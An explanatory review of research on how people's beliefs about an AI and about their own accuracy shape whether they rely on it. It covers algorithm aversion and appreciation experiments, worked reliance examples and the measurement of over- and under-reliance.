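# How Familiarity with an AI and with the Results of Relying on It Shapes People's Beliefs About It

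## What is a mental model of an AI, and what must it contain for good decisions?

A mental model of an AI is a person's beliefs about what the AI can do, where it fails and what will happen if they use it. The term comes from cognitive psychology, where it means any simplified inner picture of part of the world that lets a person take in new information and predict what comes next without much effort. *From Use to Oversight* (2026), a paper on AI writing assistants, notes that such pictures are partial, change with use and are sometimes wrong.

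These beliefs matter because in many settings the AI only recommends and a person decides, as when a doctor reads the output of a diagnostic system or a loan officer looks at a credit score. The benefit of the AI therefore depends on whether that person follows it in the right cases. Engineers met this problem long before machine learning. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, reviewed research on autopilots, process controllers and similar machinery, and described people relying on automation both too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of their benefit. Researchers on automation call the first failure misuse and the second disuse. Lee and See also distinguished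 trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. An operator may trust a controller and still leave it off because switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

### Reliance, over-reliance and under-reliance

Suppose a woman who manages a small firm's inbox must decide whether each doubtful message is genuine or a fraud, and an AI tool gives its own verdict on each one. Whenever she chooses between the tool's verdict and her own judgement, she makes a reliance decision. She delegates if she adopts the tool's verdict without revising it, which is how *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) uses the word. She over-relies when she follows the tool on messages where her own judgement would have been better, and under-relies when she rejects the tool's verdict on messages where the tool's would have been better. Selective reliance means using the tool on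 the messages where it is more accurate than she is and her own judgement on the others.

Researchers define over-reliance and under-reliance differently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experimental studies and found three ways of scoring the same behaviour. Ten studies used what the review calls the traditional view, which counts accepting any wrong advice as over-reliance and rejecting any correct advice as under-reliance. Suppose a woman thinks a forged invoice is genuine, the AI tool agrees, and she pays it. The traditional view counts this as over-reliance, even though she would have paid the invoice on her own judgement. Another ten studies looked only at cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's, which excludes the invoice. The remaining two assessed whether the AI's influence had made the decision better or worse.

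Scoring by single outcomes also counts sound choices as mistakes. If the tool is right on 80% of messages and the woman on 65%, she does well to follow it, yet one in five of the verdicts she follows will be wrong, and the traditional view counts each of those as over-reliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out that this leads to a contradiction. When people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they have evidently relied on it too little, but a count of their errors often attributes most of the loss to wrong advice they accepted, which looks like relying too much. Guo and colleagues propose taking the cases where person and AI disagree, and comparing how often the person sides with the AI with how often a perfectly rational decision-maker would do so on the same information. Under this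 measure, a sound choice that turns out badly does not count as over-reliance.

### What Steyvers and Kumar proposed

*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2024) describes a person's mental model of an AI as including both beliefs about the AI and expectations about the effects of interacting with it. For example, "The tool misses some forged invoices" is a belief about the AI, while "I will let fewer frauds through if I follow it" is an expectation about the effects of using it. To judge whether that expectation is true, a person needs some idea of how many frauds they would let through alone.

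Steyvers and Kumar were trying to reconcile experiments that seemed to disagree. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had reported in 2015 that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes preferred to rely on a human, even though the algorithm was more accurate on average. This preference is called algorithm aversion. Later experiments by Liang and colleagues (2022), Tejeda and colleagues (2022) and Kelly and colleagues (2023) let people make repeated decisions about the AI's advice, and did not find a general aversion. The participants of Tejeda and colleagues came close to the best strategy available to them. Steyvers and Kumar pointed out that people in the 2015 experiments, by contrast, made only one delegation decision and were never told the outcome.

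Based on this comparison of experiments, Steyvers and Kumar suggest that people's mental models depend on how familiar they are with the AI and on "their degree of familiarity with the outcomes of their reliance decisions". Familiarity with the AI's performance means having seen how often, and on which cases, it is right. Familiarity with outcomes means having seen the results of one's own decisions to follow the AI or not.

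Steyvers and Kumar are much more guarded about people who know something of an AI's performance but not the consequences of relying on it. They write that "it is possible" such a person has an incomplete mental model and misjudges how the AI's abilities compare with their own. "Perhaps" the person correctly thinks less of the AI after seeing its errors, but overlooks that they might do no better, or even worse, on the same problems. Both statements are conjectures. The article reports no new experiment and cites no measurement of whether the people who had turned away from the algorithm made this mistake.

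Steyvers and Kumar are more confident about people who learned the consequences of their decisions. These people seem to develop richer mental models and to switch flexibly between relying on the AI and on themselves. But the evidence comes from comparing separate experiments that differ in more than one way. People in the later experiments could make a new choice for each case, and they chose many times. Either difference could have made their behaviour more flexible, so the comparison doesn't show whether seeing results did. Seeing results also can't be the only way to learn, since Steyvers and Kumar cite experiments in which people adjusted their reliance without being told whether the AI had been right. They add that the complexity of the AI and of the task probably matters too. Someone in charge of a complicated industrial or military system may not understand it well enough to form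 a useful model, and may follow it throughout.

### Three kinds of information

"Familiarity with outcomes" can mean knowing any of three things, as the inbox example shows. The woman could learn how accurate the tool is, from a published test or by watching its verdicts on messages that are later confirmed as real or fake. She could learn how accurate she is without help, by writing down her own verdict before she looks at the tool's and checking it afterwards. She could also learn the result of the option she chose, such as finding out that an invoice she paid was forged.

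She cannot always learn from a result of this last sort how she compares with the tool. If she had already reached her own verdict, the result shows whether each of them was right, because a message is either genuine or a fraud. If she delegated without forming a view, she learns only whether the tool was right. So a person might see the results of a hundred decisions to rely on the tool and still have no evidence of how her accuracy compares with the tool's, a comparison that Steyvers and Kumar suspect people get wrong.

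In *Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration*, Holstein and Satzger (2025) argue that a person working with an AI needs to understand the subject matter, how the AI turns inputs into recommendations, and how the person's own abilities compare with the AI's. They call this last kind of understanding complementarity awareness. In their example, a factory engineer's AI system raises an alarm over a sudden drop in temperature followed by a slow rise. She can see what set off the alarm, and she knows that the pattern most likely means somebody opened the windows in winter, which doesn't affect product quality. Because she also knows that she judges this sort of thing better than the system does, she overrides it. Holstein and Satzger suggest that complementarity awareness improves with feedback on a person's own performance and with feedback that compares that performance with the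 AI's. The paper has no data on either proposition and leaves both for future experiments to test.

### The reliance rule and the cost of breaking it

Ideally, as Steyvers and Kumar put it, people rely on the AI for problems where it is more accurate than they are, and on their own judgement where it is less so. But nobody sees these accuracies directly. People act on what they believe them to be. Write A(x) for the AI's true chance of being right on a case x and H(x) for the person's own true chance, and put a small b in front for the person's belief about each. The rule is then:

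rely on the AI for case x when bA(x) > bH(x), and otherwise on oneself.

Older work on automation suggests that people roughly follow this rule. In his doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant in which they could use automatic controllers or do the work by hand. A statistical model based on their trust in the controllers, their confidence in their own manual control and their individual biases accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in how much they used the three controllers. Pak, McLaughlin and Baldwin (2016), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, put the finding more simply, citing Lee and Moray's 1994 article from the same research: people often go without automation when their confidence in doing a task exceeds their trust in the automation. Ratings of trust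 and confidence are not beliefs about percentages, so the results fit the rule only loosely, but they do show that people's beliefs about themselves played a part in their decisions to rely on automation.

Much theoretical work focuses on the AI's side of the comparison. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), for instance, models a worker who acts on the success rate she believes the AI to have. She may over-rely if her estimate is too high and under-relies if it is too low. Under the rule, however, the choice depends on which of the two believed success rates is higher, so an error in either can reverse it.

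A mistaken belief about how accurate the person or the AI is does no harm if it still ranks the two correctly. When the ranking is wrong, the expected loss in accuracy on case x is the true difference between them, |A(x) − H(x)|, however large or small the mistake was. Someone who is right 79% of the time and wrongly prefers her own judgment to that of an AI that is right 80% of the time makes, on average, one extra error per hundred cases. Guo and colleagues argue on the same grounds that reliance should be measured by what it gains or loses. In their limiting case, neither the person nor the AI has any information about the right answer, so every level of reliance, from never to always, does equally badly.

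Suppose the tool is right on 80% of doubtful messages and the woman with the inbox is right on 65%. She believes the figures are 95% and 85%. Both estimates are too high, but she correctly ranks the tool above herself, so she follows it and gets 80% of the messages right. After watching the tool make mistakes for a few weeks, she lowers her estimate of it to 80%, which is exactly correct. She has learned nothing about her own accuracy in that time and still believes she is right 85% of the time. She now ranks herself above the tool, so she stops using it and gets 65% right.

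| What she has learned | Believed accuracy of the tool | Believed accuracy of herself | Whom she follows | Right per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 95% | 85% | The tool | 80 |
| The tool's accuracy | 80% | 85% | Herself | 65 |
| The tool's accuracy and her own | 80% | 65% | The tool | 80 |

Her beliefs have become more accurate, but she gets 15 fewer messages right. Learning that her own accuracy was 65% would have prevented this. Even a rough estimate would have been enough, because she would still have ranked the tool first if she had put her own accuracy anywhere below 80%.

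The harm depends on which is more accurate, the tool or the person. If the true figures were swapped, the tool would be right on 65% of messages and she would be right on 80%. Her starting beliefs would still be 95% for the tool and 85% for herself, so at first she would follow the tool and get 65% right. After seeing its errors, she would lower her estimate of it to 65%, switch to her own judgement and get 80% right. The same experience, with the same gap in it, would now help her. Seeing an AI's errors does harm when the AI is more accurate than the person, but she overestimates her own accuracy by enough to rate herself above her corrected estimate of the AI.

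A single average for each party is not enough to decide which messages to delegate. Suppose half the doubtful messages claim to come from companies and half from people the woman knows. The tool is right on 95% of the company messages and 65% of the personal ones. She can only guess on the company messages, so she gets 50% right, but she knows how her acquaintances write and is right on 80% of theirs. The overall figures are still 80% for the tool and 65% for her. If she knows only these averages, her best option is to follow the tool on every message and get 80% right. If she knows the figures for each kind of message, she can leave the company messages to the tool, judge the personal ones herself and get 87.5% right, which is better than either would do alone. If she instead judges the company messages herself and leaves the personal ones to the tool, she delegates just as many messages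 but gets only 57.5% right.

How often a person follows an AI is thus a poor measure of how well they use it. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a starker example, in which an AI is right two times out of three and a person follows it two times out of three. If the person overrides only the wrong recommendations, every final decision is right. If they override only correct ones, just a third of the final decisions are right. Guo and colleagues therefore separate the performance people lose by following the AI too often or too seldom from the performance they lose by failing to distinguish cases where the AI does better from cases where they do.

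Steyvers and Kumar are not sure that people compare two estimates in this way. They think it plausible that people learn to work with an AI by repeating whatever has worked, with no explicit picture of what the AI can do. The reliance rule would still be the right standard for judging these people's choices, but the remedy for poor choices might differ. Telling the woman that she is right on only 65% of messages should change her mind at once if she is comparing estimates, but if she is repeating what has worked, the figure may have little effect until she has seen the results of following the tool and of going without it.

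## What do people expect of an AI, and how do its mistakes change their beliefs?

People form beliefs about an AI before they use it, based on what they have heard, other machines they know and the kind of task it does. These starting beliefs affect what they learn from its mistakes. The woman with the inbox came to think less of her fraud detector because she had expected so much of it. If she had expected it to be right only 60% of the time, the same record would have raised her opinion of it.

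### Beliefs before use

When researchers ask people to imagine choosing between a human's advice and an AI's, their choices depend on the task. In the studies that Steyvers and Kumar review, people preferred humans when the stakes were high, especially in moral dilemmas about life and death. They preferred AI for tasks that seemed to depend on measurable facts, and seeing figures on the AI's performance made them more willing to rely on it.

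Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, observed what people did with advice instead of asking what they would prefer. In one experiment, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph, saw a piece of advice and then guessed again. Everyone saw the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off the truth. Some participants read that an algorithm had computed it from earlier participants' guesses, and others that it was the average of those guesses. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm did nothing except take the average. Logg and colleagues then measured how far each person had moved towards the advice:

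weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

A person who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it completely scores 1. The average was 0.45 when people thought the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from other people. At those averages, someone who first guessed 143 pounds would move to 152 if they thought the advice came from an algorithm and to 149 if they thought it came from people. The algorithm label also increased the weight people gave to forecasts of songs' chart positions (215 people) and to forecasts of how attractive one person would find another (286 people). Logg and colleagues asked 199 researchers in the field to predict how people would respond to the advice about attraction, and the researchers expected the algorithm label to reduce the weight people gave it.

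In an experiment where 403 people chose which estimate would determine their bonus, this preference for algorithmic advice was weaker when the alternative was their own estimate. The preference was also weaker among experts. A group of 70 national security professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than 301 laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result.

Logg and colleagues point out that someone who chooses their own estimate over an algorithm's may distrust the algorithm or may trust themselves too much. Earlier studies found that people also discount advice from other humans, typically moving only 30–35% of the way towards one other person's estimate when going halfway would usually be more accurate. By that standard, the participants who guessed weights relied too little even on the algorithm, since its estimate averaged the guesses of 415 people and should have counted for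 more than any one person's.

People's beliefs about current AI systems also depend on how others describe those systems. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 470 American adults without special knowledge of AI in November 2024. They assigned each person to watch either no video or a video of about five minutes that presented large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, as machines, as tools or as companions. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far language models possess each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions or feeling tired. The average rating was 2.76 among people who had watched the companion video and 2.40 among everyone else. The companion video had the same effect on a new sample of 604 people in August 2025.

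Believing that language models have richer minds was not associated with trusting their answers more. Trust in the models' outputs was highest after the tool video (4.77 out of 7) and lowest after the companion video (4.31). The August 2025 participants also answered eight factual questions with help from Theta, a fictional assistant whose answers the researchers had generated in advance with GPT-4o. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. People gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, whichever video they saw. The one difference was that people who watched the machine video followed self-contradictory answers 57% of the time, compared with 62% across the whole sample. The videos changed people's beliefs about language models much more than their reliance on Theta.

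Using Theta seems to have lowered some people's expectations. Among those who had watched the tool video, people who rated language models' cognitive capacities, such as reasoning and knowing things, before answering the questions gave an average of 5.33, while those who rated them afterward gave 4.79. The average was also lower in the companion video group, at 5.41 compared with 5.83. But there was no reliable drop across all participants, so this is weak evidence that a language model's visible faults lower people's opinion of it.

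### How good people expect a machine to be

Researchers often explain algorithm aversion by supposing that people expect machines to be nearly perfect and so judge them harshly for ordinary mistakes. Steyvers and Kumar mention a milder version, in which errors put people off, presumably because they expected algorithms to perform better. Logg and colleagues cite a 2002 article by Dzindolet, Pierce, Beck and Dawe among the influential papers in which people relied more on human judgement after seeing an algorithm err. But we can't tell how good people expected a machine to be just because they turned away from it after an error.

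In one experiment in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked participants to predict how US states ranked, from 1 to 50, by the number of airline passengers departing from them. A statistical model, which the researchers had fitted to passenger data from earlier years, also predicted the ranks, using the same five facts about each state that participants were given. Participants who had not yet seen any predictions expected the model to get 30.4 of the 50 ranks exactly right and expected to get 16.7 right themselves. The model actually got 6.0 right, and participants got 2.2.

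These people greatly overestimated how often the model would be exactly right, though the 61% of ranks they expected was still some way short of perfection. They overestimated themselves by an even larger proportion. When the researchers asked how far off an average prediction would be, the same people were close to the truth. They guessed 5.1 ranks for the model and 8.1 for themselves, and the true figures were 4.3 and 8.3, so if anything they slightly overestimated the model's typical error. Whether people expect too much of a model therefore depends on how researchers ask.

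### Five experiments on seeing a model err

The airline experiment was one of five in which Dietvorst and colleagues tested whether seeing a model's errors makes people less willing to use it. In Study 1, 361 people at a university laboratory played the part of admissions officers for a business school. They read eight facts about each real past applicant, such as test scores and interview quality, and predicted how successful the applicant had been. Success meant the applicant's percentile among classmates on a combination of grades, classmates' respect and later career. A statistical model built from the records of hundreds of past students made predictions from the same facts.

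The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups:

- The control group saw no predictions before making its choice.
- The "own" group made 15 predictions and learned the applicant's true percentile after each.
- The "model" group saw 15 of the model's predictions, each with the true percentile.
- The "both" group made 15 predictions and after each one saw its own prediction, the model's and the truth together.

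Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would count for all of the next ten applicants. They would earn a dollar for each counted prediction that fell within five percentiles of the truth. Whatever they chose, they then made the ten predictions themselves and saw the model's prediction each time, but nobody told them which was closer.

Study 2 (206 people) put everyone in the "both" group and varied the payment rule. Studies 3a (410 people) and 3b (1,036 people) used the airline task online, with ten practice predictions and one paid prediction. Study 4 (354 people) returned to the business school, but participants chose between the model's predictions and those of a stranger who had taken part in Study 1, and could not choose their own.

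The model was the better choice in every group of every study. People's average error was 15–29% larger than the model's in the business-school task and 90–97% larger in the airline task. Yet in all four studies that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to choose it. Seeing the human's predictions did not make people significantly less likely to choose the human.

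*Reproducing the original findings*, an online re-analysis of the original data from Study 3b, lists how many people in each group chose the model. The table below shows those choices alongside each group's beliefs.

| Group in Study 3b | Chose the model | Exact ranks expected from the model, out of 50 | Exact ranks expected from oneself, out of 50 | Average error expected from the model, in ranks | Average error expected from oneself, in ranks |
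|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 54% | 30.4 | 16.7 | 5.1 | 8.1 |
| Own | 60% | 25.2 | 8.4 | 4.9 | 8.7 |
| Model | 44% | 15.2 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 7.3 |
| Both | 42% | 15.8 | 8.6 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| True figures | | 6.0 | 2.2 | 4.3 | 8.3 |

In Study 1, Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants what percentage of predictions would fall within five percentiles of the truth. Each prediction that close earned a dollar. Over ten predictions, the model would have earned an average of $1.78 and people $1.38, so the true percentages were about 18% for the model and 14% for people. Participants also rated their confidence in each set of predictions from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot).

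| Group in Study 1 | Believed accuracy of the model | Believed accuracy of oneself | Confidence in the model | Confidence in oneself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 47% | 37% | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Own | 48% | 27% | 3.17 | 2.47 |
| Model | 28% | 33% | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| Both | 37% | 32% | 2.63 | 2.66 |
| True figures | 18% | 14% | | |

### What people learned from the errors

Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people learn more readily from a model's mistakes than from a human's, and participants' confidence ratings support this. In all four studies that made the comparison, participants who had seen the model's predictions were less confident in it than those who had not. Seeing the human's predictions significantly lowered confidence in the human only in Study 4.

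People's numerical estimates fell more evenly for the model and for themselves. In Study 3b, seeing the model's predictions halved the number of exact ranks people expected from it, from 30.4 to 15.2, and seeing their own predictions halved the number they expected from themselves, from 16.7 to 8.4. In Study 1, people who had seen only their own predictions lowered their estimate of their own accuracy from 37% to 27%. People did learn that they were worse than they had thought, even though their general confidence hardly changed.

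Steyvers and Kumar suggested that people who see an AI's errors may rightly think less of it without realising that they would do no better. The estimates from the "model" group in Study 1 fit this suggestion. Its members put the model at 28% and themselves at 33%, although the model was more accurate. They had corrected much of their overestimate of the model but little of their overestimate of themselves. The same reversal appeared in Study 4, where people who had seen only the model's predictions thought it would be close 38% of the time and the stranger 41%.

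The "model" group in Study 3b is an exception. Its members had seen no predictions of their own, but they expected to get only 9.1 ranks exactly right, compared with 16.7 in the control group. Apparently they took the model's misses as a sign that the task was hard for anyone. They still believed, correctly, that the model would get more ranks exactly right and have a smaller average error than they would, yet more than half of them bet on themselves.

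The size of the model's advantage may explain why one group reversed the ranking and the other kept it. The advantage was modest in the business-school task (Study 1) and large in the airline task (Study 3b), and the control groups expected this pattern. They put the model 10 percentage points ahead of themselves in Study 1 and thought it would get nearly twice as many exact ranks as they would in Study 3b. A lower opinion of the model may be enough to reverse a small believed advantage but not a large one. Dietvorst and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the tasks differed in other ways.

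### Did people simply lack the comparison?

Steyvers and Kumar are right that the 2015 participants made only one choice and could not learn from its result. Participants in Study 1 found out what they had earned only after answering the last question about their beliefs. Because the choice covered all ten predictions, participants also could not use the model for some applicants and their own judgement for others.

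The "both" group, however, could compare its own errors with the model's, because it saw both on the same cases, together with the correct answers. If people avoid a model because they have seen its errors and not their own, this group should have chosen the model more often than the "model" group did. In Study 3b, it chose the model slightly less often than the "model" group (42% compared with 44%) and much less often than the "own" group (60%), which had seen only its own errors.

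The side-by-side record was short, but that probably doesn't fully explain why people who saw it were less likely to choose the model. Chance can hide a small advantage over 15 cases, and in Study 1, 29 of the 90 people in the "both" group did not see the model beat them on average error. In Study 3b, where the model made about half as much error as participants did, only 25 of 255 did not. Dietvorst and colleagues repeated their analysis without these people. In Studies 1, 3b and 4, those who had seen the model win were still less likely to choose it than people who had not seen it perform. In Study 3a the difference was in the same direction but could have been due to chance (p = .11).

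Most people who had seen the model perform bet on the human, even though they seem to have understood that the model did better. The "both" group in Study 3b made an average error of 8.3 ranks in practice and estimated its usual error at 8.3. It overestimated the model's error, putting it at 6.5 ranks when the average in practice was 4.4, but still rated the model as more accurate than itself. The "both" group in Study 1 also rated the model above itself, at 37% to 32%.

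These are group averages, so they could hide people who ranked themselves first and bet on themselves for that reason. But Dietvorst and colleagues also looked at individual beliefs. In Study 3b, they singled out people who thought the model more likely than themselves to make perfect predictions. Among these people, 63% of those who had not seen the model perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had. The other 45% of those who had seen its errors bet on themselves despite this belief.

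Across all five studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human. Most people chose the model only when they were more confident in it. Written in the terms of the reliance rule, with bA for the believed accuracy of the AI and bH for that of the human, their behaviour looks more like this:

rely on the AI when bA > bH + m, and otherwise on the human,

where m is a margin by which the AI has to be ahead. Seeing the model's errors seems to have lowered bA and raised m as well, because people with the same difference in confidence were less likely to choose the model if they had seen it perform. Dietvorst and colleagues offer two explanations for this. People may not mean much by a confidence rating for a model they have never seen at work, or the rating may fail to capture how much they dislike a model they have seen err.

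Participants reported all of these beliefs after making their choice, and in Study 1 after making the ten paid predictions as well. People who had just chosen themselves over the model had a reason to overstate their own accuracy. If they did, they thought even more highly of the model, relative to themselves, than they reported, which would make their choice harder to explain by mistaken beliefs about accuracy.

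People's confidence in themselves still mattered. In Study 2, some participants were paid for every prediction within 20 percentiles of the truth, a much easier target than five. They were less likely to choose the model than participants under the other payment rules. They were about as confident in the model (2.84 compared with 2.73) but more confident in themselves (3.20 compared with 2.67), and this difference in self-confidence statistically explained at least part of the payment rule's effect on their choices.

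The "both" condition is therefore evidence against the idea that a missing comparison explains algorithm aversion, at least in Study 3b, where the comparison was clear and people on average drew the right conclusion from it. It does not test the other half of Steyvers and Kumar's proposal, that people need to see the results of their own decisions to rely on an AI. People in the "both" group knew what each option would have produced in 15 cases, which is more information than they would get by delegating 15 times without forming a view of their own. But they had not chosen the model, been paid for the result and then chosen again. If repeated decisions with visible results do make people more willing to use a better model, the practice of choosing or the money at stake may be part of the reason, along with the information.

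### Why an error counts for more when a machine makes it

Dietvorst and colleagues found no support for psychologists' suggestion, made before 2015, that people want a perfect forecast and think only a human has a real chance of making one, even if they accept that a model is better on average. In every group the researchers asked, people thought the model more likely than the human to make a perfect prediction. Later research by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti, which Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes, revives a version of the idea. It suggests that people accept more very bad forecasts from humans in exchange for a better chance of a very good one, particularly when outcomes are uncertain. This is hard to apply to Study 3b, where people expected the model to be exactly right more often than they would be.

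People may also think that a human can improve and a model can't. Participants in Studies 2 to 4 compared the two on a scale from 1 (the model is much better) to 5 (the human is much better). They rated humans better at learning from mistakes, with averages between 3.67 and 3.91, and at getting better with practice. They rated the model better at weighing information consistently and at avoiding obvious mistakes. In WPSU's *Embrace Your Inner Algorithm* (2015), the psychologist Tania Lombrozo suggested that people who assume a model applies a fixed rule could treat its error as evidence that the rule is bad. She contrasted this with a human's error, which can have many explanations and leaves room for improvement. That reasoning would be sensible for an analyst hired for years, but the human in these experiments had no opportunity to improve because nobody received feedback during the paid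 predictions and Studies 3a and 3b had only one paid prediction.

Lombrozo also doubted that "aversion" was the right word. A person can prefer Thai food to Indian food without being averse to Indian food, and people who rely on themselves rather than the model may just mistakenly believe they have relevant information that the model lacks. This mistake would explain some of the choices in Study 1, but it doesn't easily explain why so many people in Study 3b bet against the option they expected to be more accurate.

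*An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (2024) includes the wish for agency and control, moral or emotional qualms, and the belief that humans have unique skills among its proposed causes, none of which concern accuracy. A wish for control would produce the margin m, and it fits the finding that people use an imperfect algorithm more readily when they can adjust its forecasts. But control can't be the whole cause. Study 4's participants chose between the model and a stranger, so they gave up control either way, yet seeing the model's errors still made them less likely to choose it. They did bet on the model more often than Study 1's participants, whose alternative was to bet on themselves, but this compares two separate experiments.

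### How general is algorithm aversion?

Others have often cited the 2015 article for a claim it doesn't make. Logg and colleagues give the example of a 2017 article that cites it as evidence that people trust humans more than computers. But the 2015 control groups chose the model more often than the human. In Study 3b, 54% of the control group did so, as did 60% of people who had seen only their own predictions. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people became less willing to use a model after seeing it err, which fits well with Logg and colleagues' finding that people preferred algorithmic advice when they had not seen the algorithm make mistakes.

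The evidence for this loss within the original article is fairly strong, though not uniform. Dietvorst and colleagues had seen weaker results in similar studies before Study 3a, so they repeated it as Study 3b with about two and a half times as many people to rule out luck, and they found the effect again. *Reproducing the original findings* confirmed the published statistics for Study 3b using the same data. This shows that the analysis was correct, but not that new participants would behave the same way.

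Some experiments with other systems and tasks found no general preference for humans over algorithms. Logg and colleagues cite Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga (1998), whose participants considered logic problems and agreed more with an argument when they thought it came from an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's reasoning, than when they thought it came from a human. Dijkstra (1999) found that this preference persisted after participants saw the system err. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) reports a preregistered online experiment in which people evaluated answers to economic questions, with varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. Participants did not systematically favour the human answers, which is evidence against a general dislike of algorithms. It is not a failed replication of the 2015 result,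 which concerned what happens after people see a model's record of errors.

Organisations also leave useful algorithms unused. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), a later article by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, cites a 2003 survey of 240 firms by Sanders and Manrodt. Many of the firms did not use algorithms for forecasting, and those that did made fewer forecasting errors. A survey like this can't show whether the firms without algorithms had tried one and given up on it after errors, or had never tried one.

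A 2020 dispute in the journal *Judgment and Decision Making* concerned how much accuracy matters to people who dislike relying on a machine. In 2019 Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge had published a series of experiments on medical AI, most of which asked people to imagine choosing between a human and an automated provider of care. When the two were equally accurate, people preferred the human. In three of the experiments, Longoni and colleagues told participants how accurate a human provider and a second provider, either another human or an AI, had been, and asked them to rate their preference between the two from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no preference. The researchers described people as resistant to medical AI even when it performed better.

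Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, re-examined the published averages. Wherever the AI was more accurate than the human, the average preference was on the AI's side of the scale, between 4.64 and 5.97. Assuming groups of equal size, Pezzo and Beckstead calculated that all six of these averages were reliably above 4. Participants favoured a more accurate AI less strongly than they favoured a human with the same advantage in accuracy, which is the difference Longoni and colleagues had measured, but they still favoured the AI over the less accurate human.

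Longoni and colleagues replied that they had never claimed people always reject medical AI, and that they see the type of provider, human or machine, as one consideration people weigh against others. In another of their experiments, people chose among providers that differed in type, accuracy and price. Type mattered most, accuracy almost as much, and price far less. A large enough advantage in accuracy could therefore outweigh the dislike of a machine. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) welcomed the clarification in a second note, but observed that, to their knowledge, none of the more than 25 articles citing the 2019 experiments had mentioned this qualification, and that some had cited them as evidence of the opposite.

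By the end of the exchange, the two sides largely agreed on a position that can be written with the same margin, m. People choose the AI when they believe its advantage in accuracy is greater than m. The medical participants chose the AI when it was only somewhat better, while many people in Study 3b did not choose a model that made half as much error as they did. The medical participants read a summary of each provider's accuracy, never watched the AI make a mistake, and made hypothetical choices between two providers, with no money at stake and no option to rely on their own judgement. The participants in Study 3b watched a model miss real answers and then had to decide whether to bet against their own judgement. The two sets of experiments differ in too many ways to show which difference made people demand a larger advantage.

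## Do people recognise when they would do worse than the AI?

Steyvers and Kumar's suggestion fits only those people in the 2015 experiments who rated themselves above a more accurate model. To find out how common this mistake is, researchers need to ask people how accurate they and the AI are on the same task, then check both answers against the actual results.

People can misjudge either their unaided skill or their aided performance, and the difference matters. For the woman with the inbox, unaided skill is how many messages she would get right without the tool, and aided performance is how many she gets right with it. The reliance rule compares the tool's accuracy with her unaided skill. If she thinks she and the tool together get 95% of messages right when they really get 80%, she may become careless, but she can still know that she would do worse alone.

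### Estimates of oneself, other people and AI

In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) asked 203 people to estimate their own scores and another player's on the same trivia questions. The experiment ran in January 2023 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Each person answered 16 sets of 12 questions about art history, video games, cities or maths, and estimated both scores after each set.

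The other player was an AI system for half the participants and a real person from a pilot study for the other half. The researchers used language models of the time, including versions of GPT-3, and chose models that did about as well on each topic as the human players. A third of the participants never learned any scores. The rest saw their own real score and the other player's after each pair of estimates. Everyone could earn up to $2 for estimating the other player's scores accurately.

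Participants who got no feedback thought the AI had beaten them by an average of 3.0 questions per set, a quarter of the total. They thought other people had beaten them by only 0.8 questions. So without any evidence about the AI's performance, people generally assumed it was better than they were.

Participants who got feedback mostly changed their estimates during the first four to six sets. After 16 sets, they still rated the more accurate AIs slightly higher, by about 0.6 questions, than human players who had done equally well. The less accurate AIs scored about three questions per set below the average participant, yet by the end people expected these AIs to score about as well as they did themselves. They failed to notice that the AI was worse, which is the reverse of the mistake Steyvers and Kumar describe. Feedback also did little to correct people's estimates of their own scores,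 even though they saw their actual scores after every set.

Steyvers and Kumar cite Kelly and colleagues' experiment alongside others in which people decided whether to take an AI's advice. But Kelly and colleagues' participants never had to choose between the AI's answers and their own, so we know what they believed about the AI but not whether they would have relied on it.

### Do people judge an AI by reference to themselves?

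A person who finds a set of questions hard might conclude that an AI would find it hard too. To test this, Kelly and colleagues adapted item response theory, a method from educational testing that separates how able a person is from how hard a question is. A common form of it is:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(a − d)))

Here a is the person's ability and d is the question's difficulty, measured on the same scale. When they are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The slope s sets how quickly that chance rises as ability increases relative to difficulty, and Kelly and colleagues in effect fixed it at 1. A second step turns the probability into a score from 0 to 12, with some random error.

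Their innovation was to fit this formula to people's estimates as well as their real scores. When the formula is fitted to estimates, a is the ability a participant seems to attribute to a player, and d is how hard the participant seems to think the questions are for that player. Participants don't report these numbers directly, so a statistical program works out which values would make their estimates likely.

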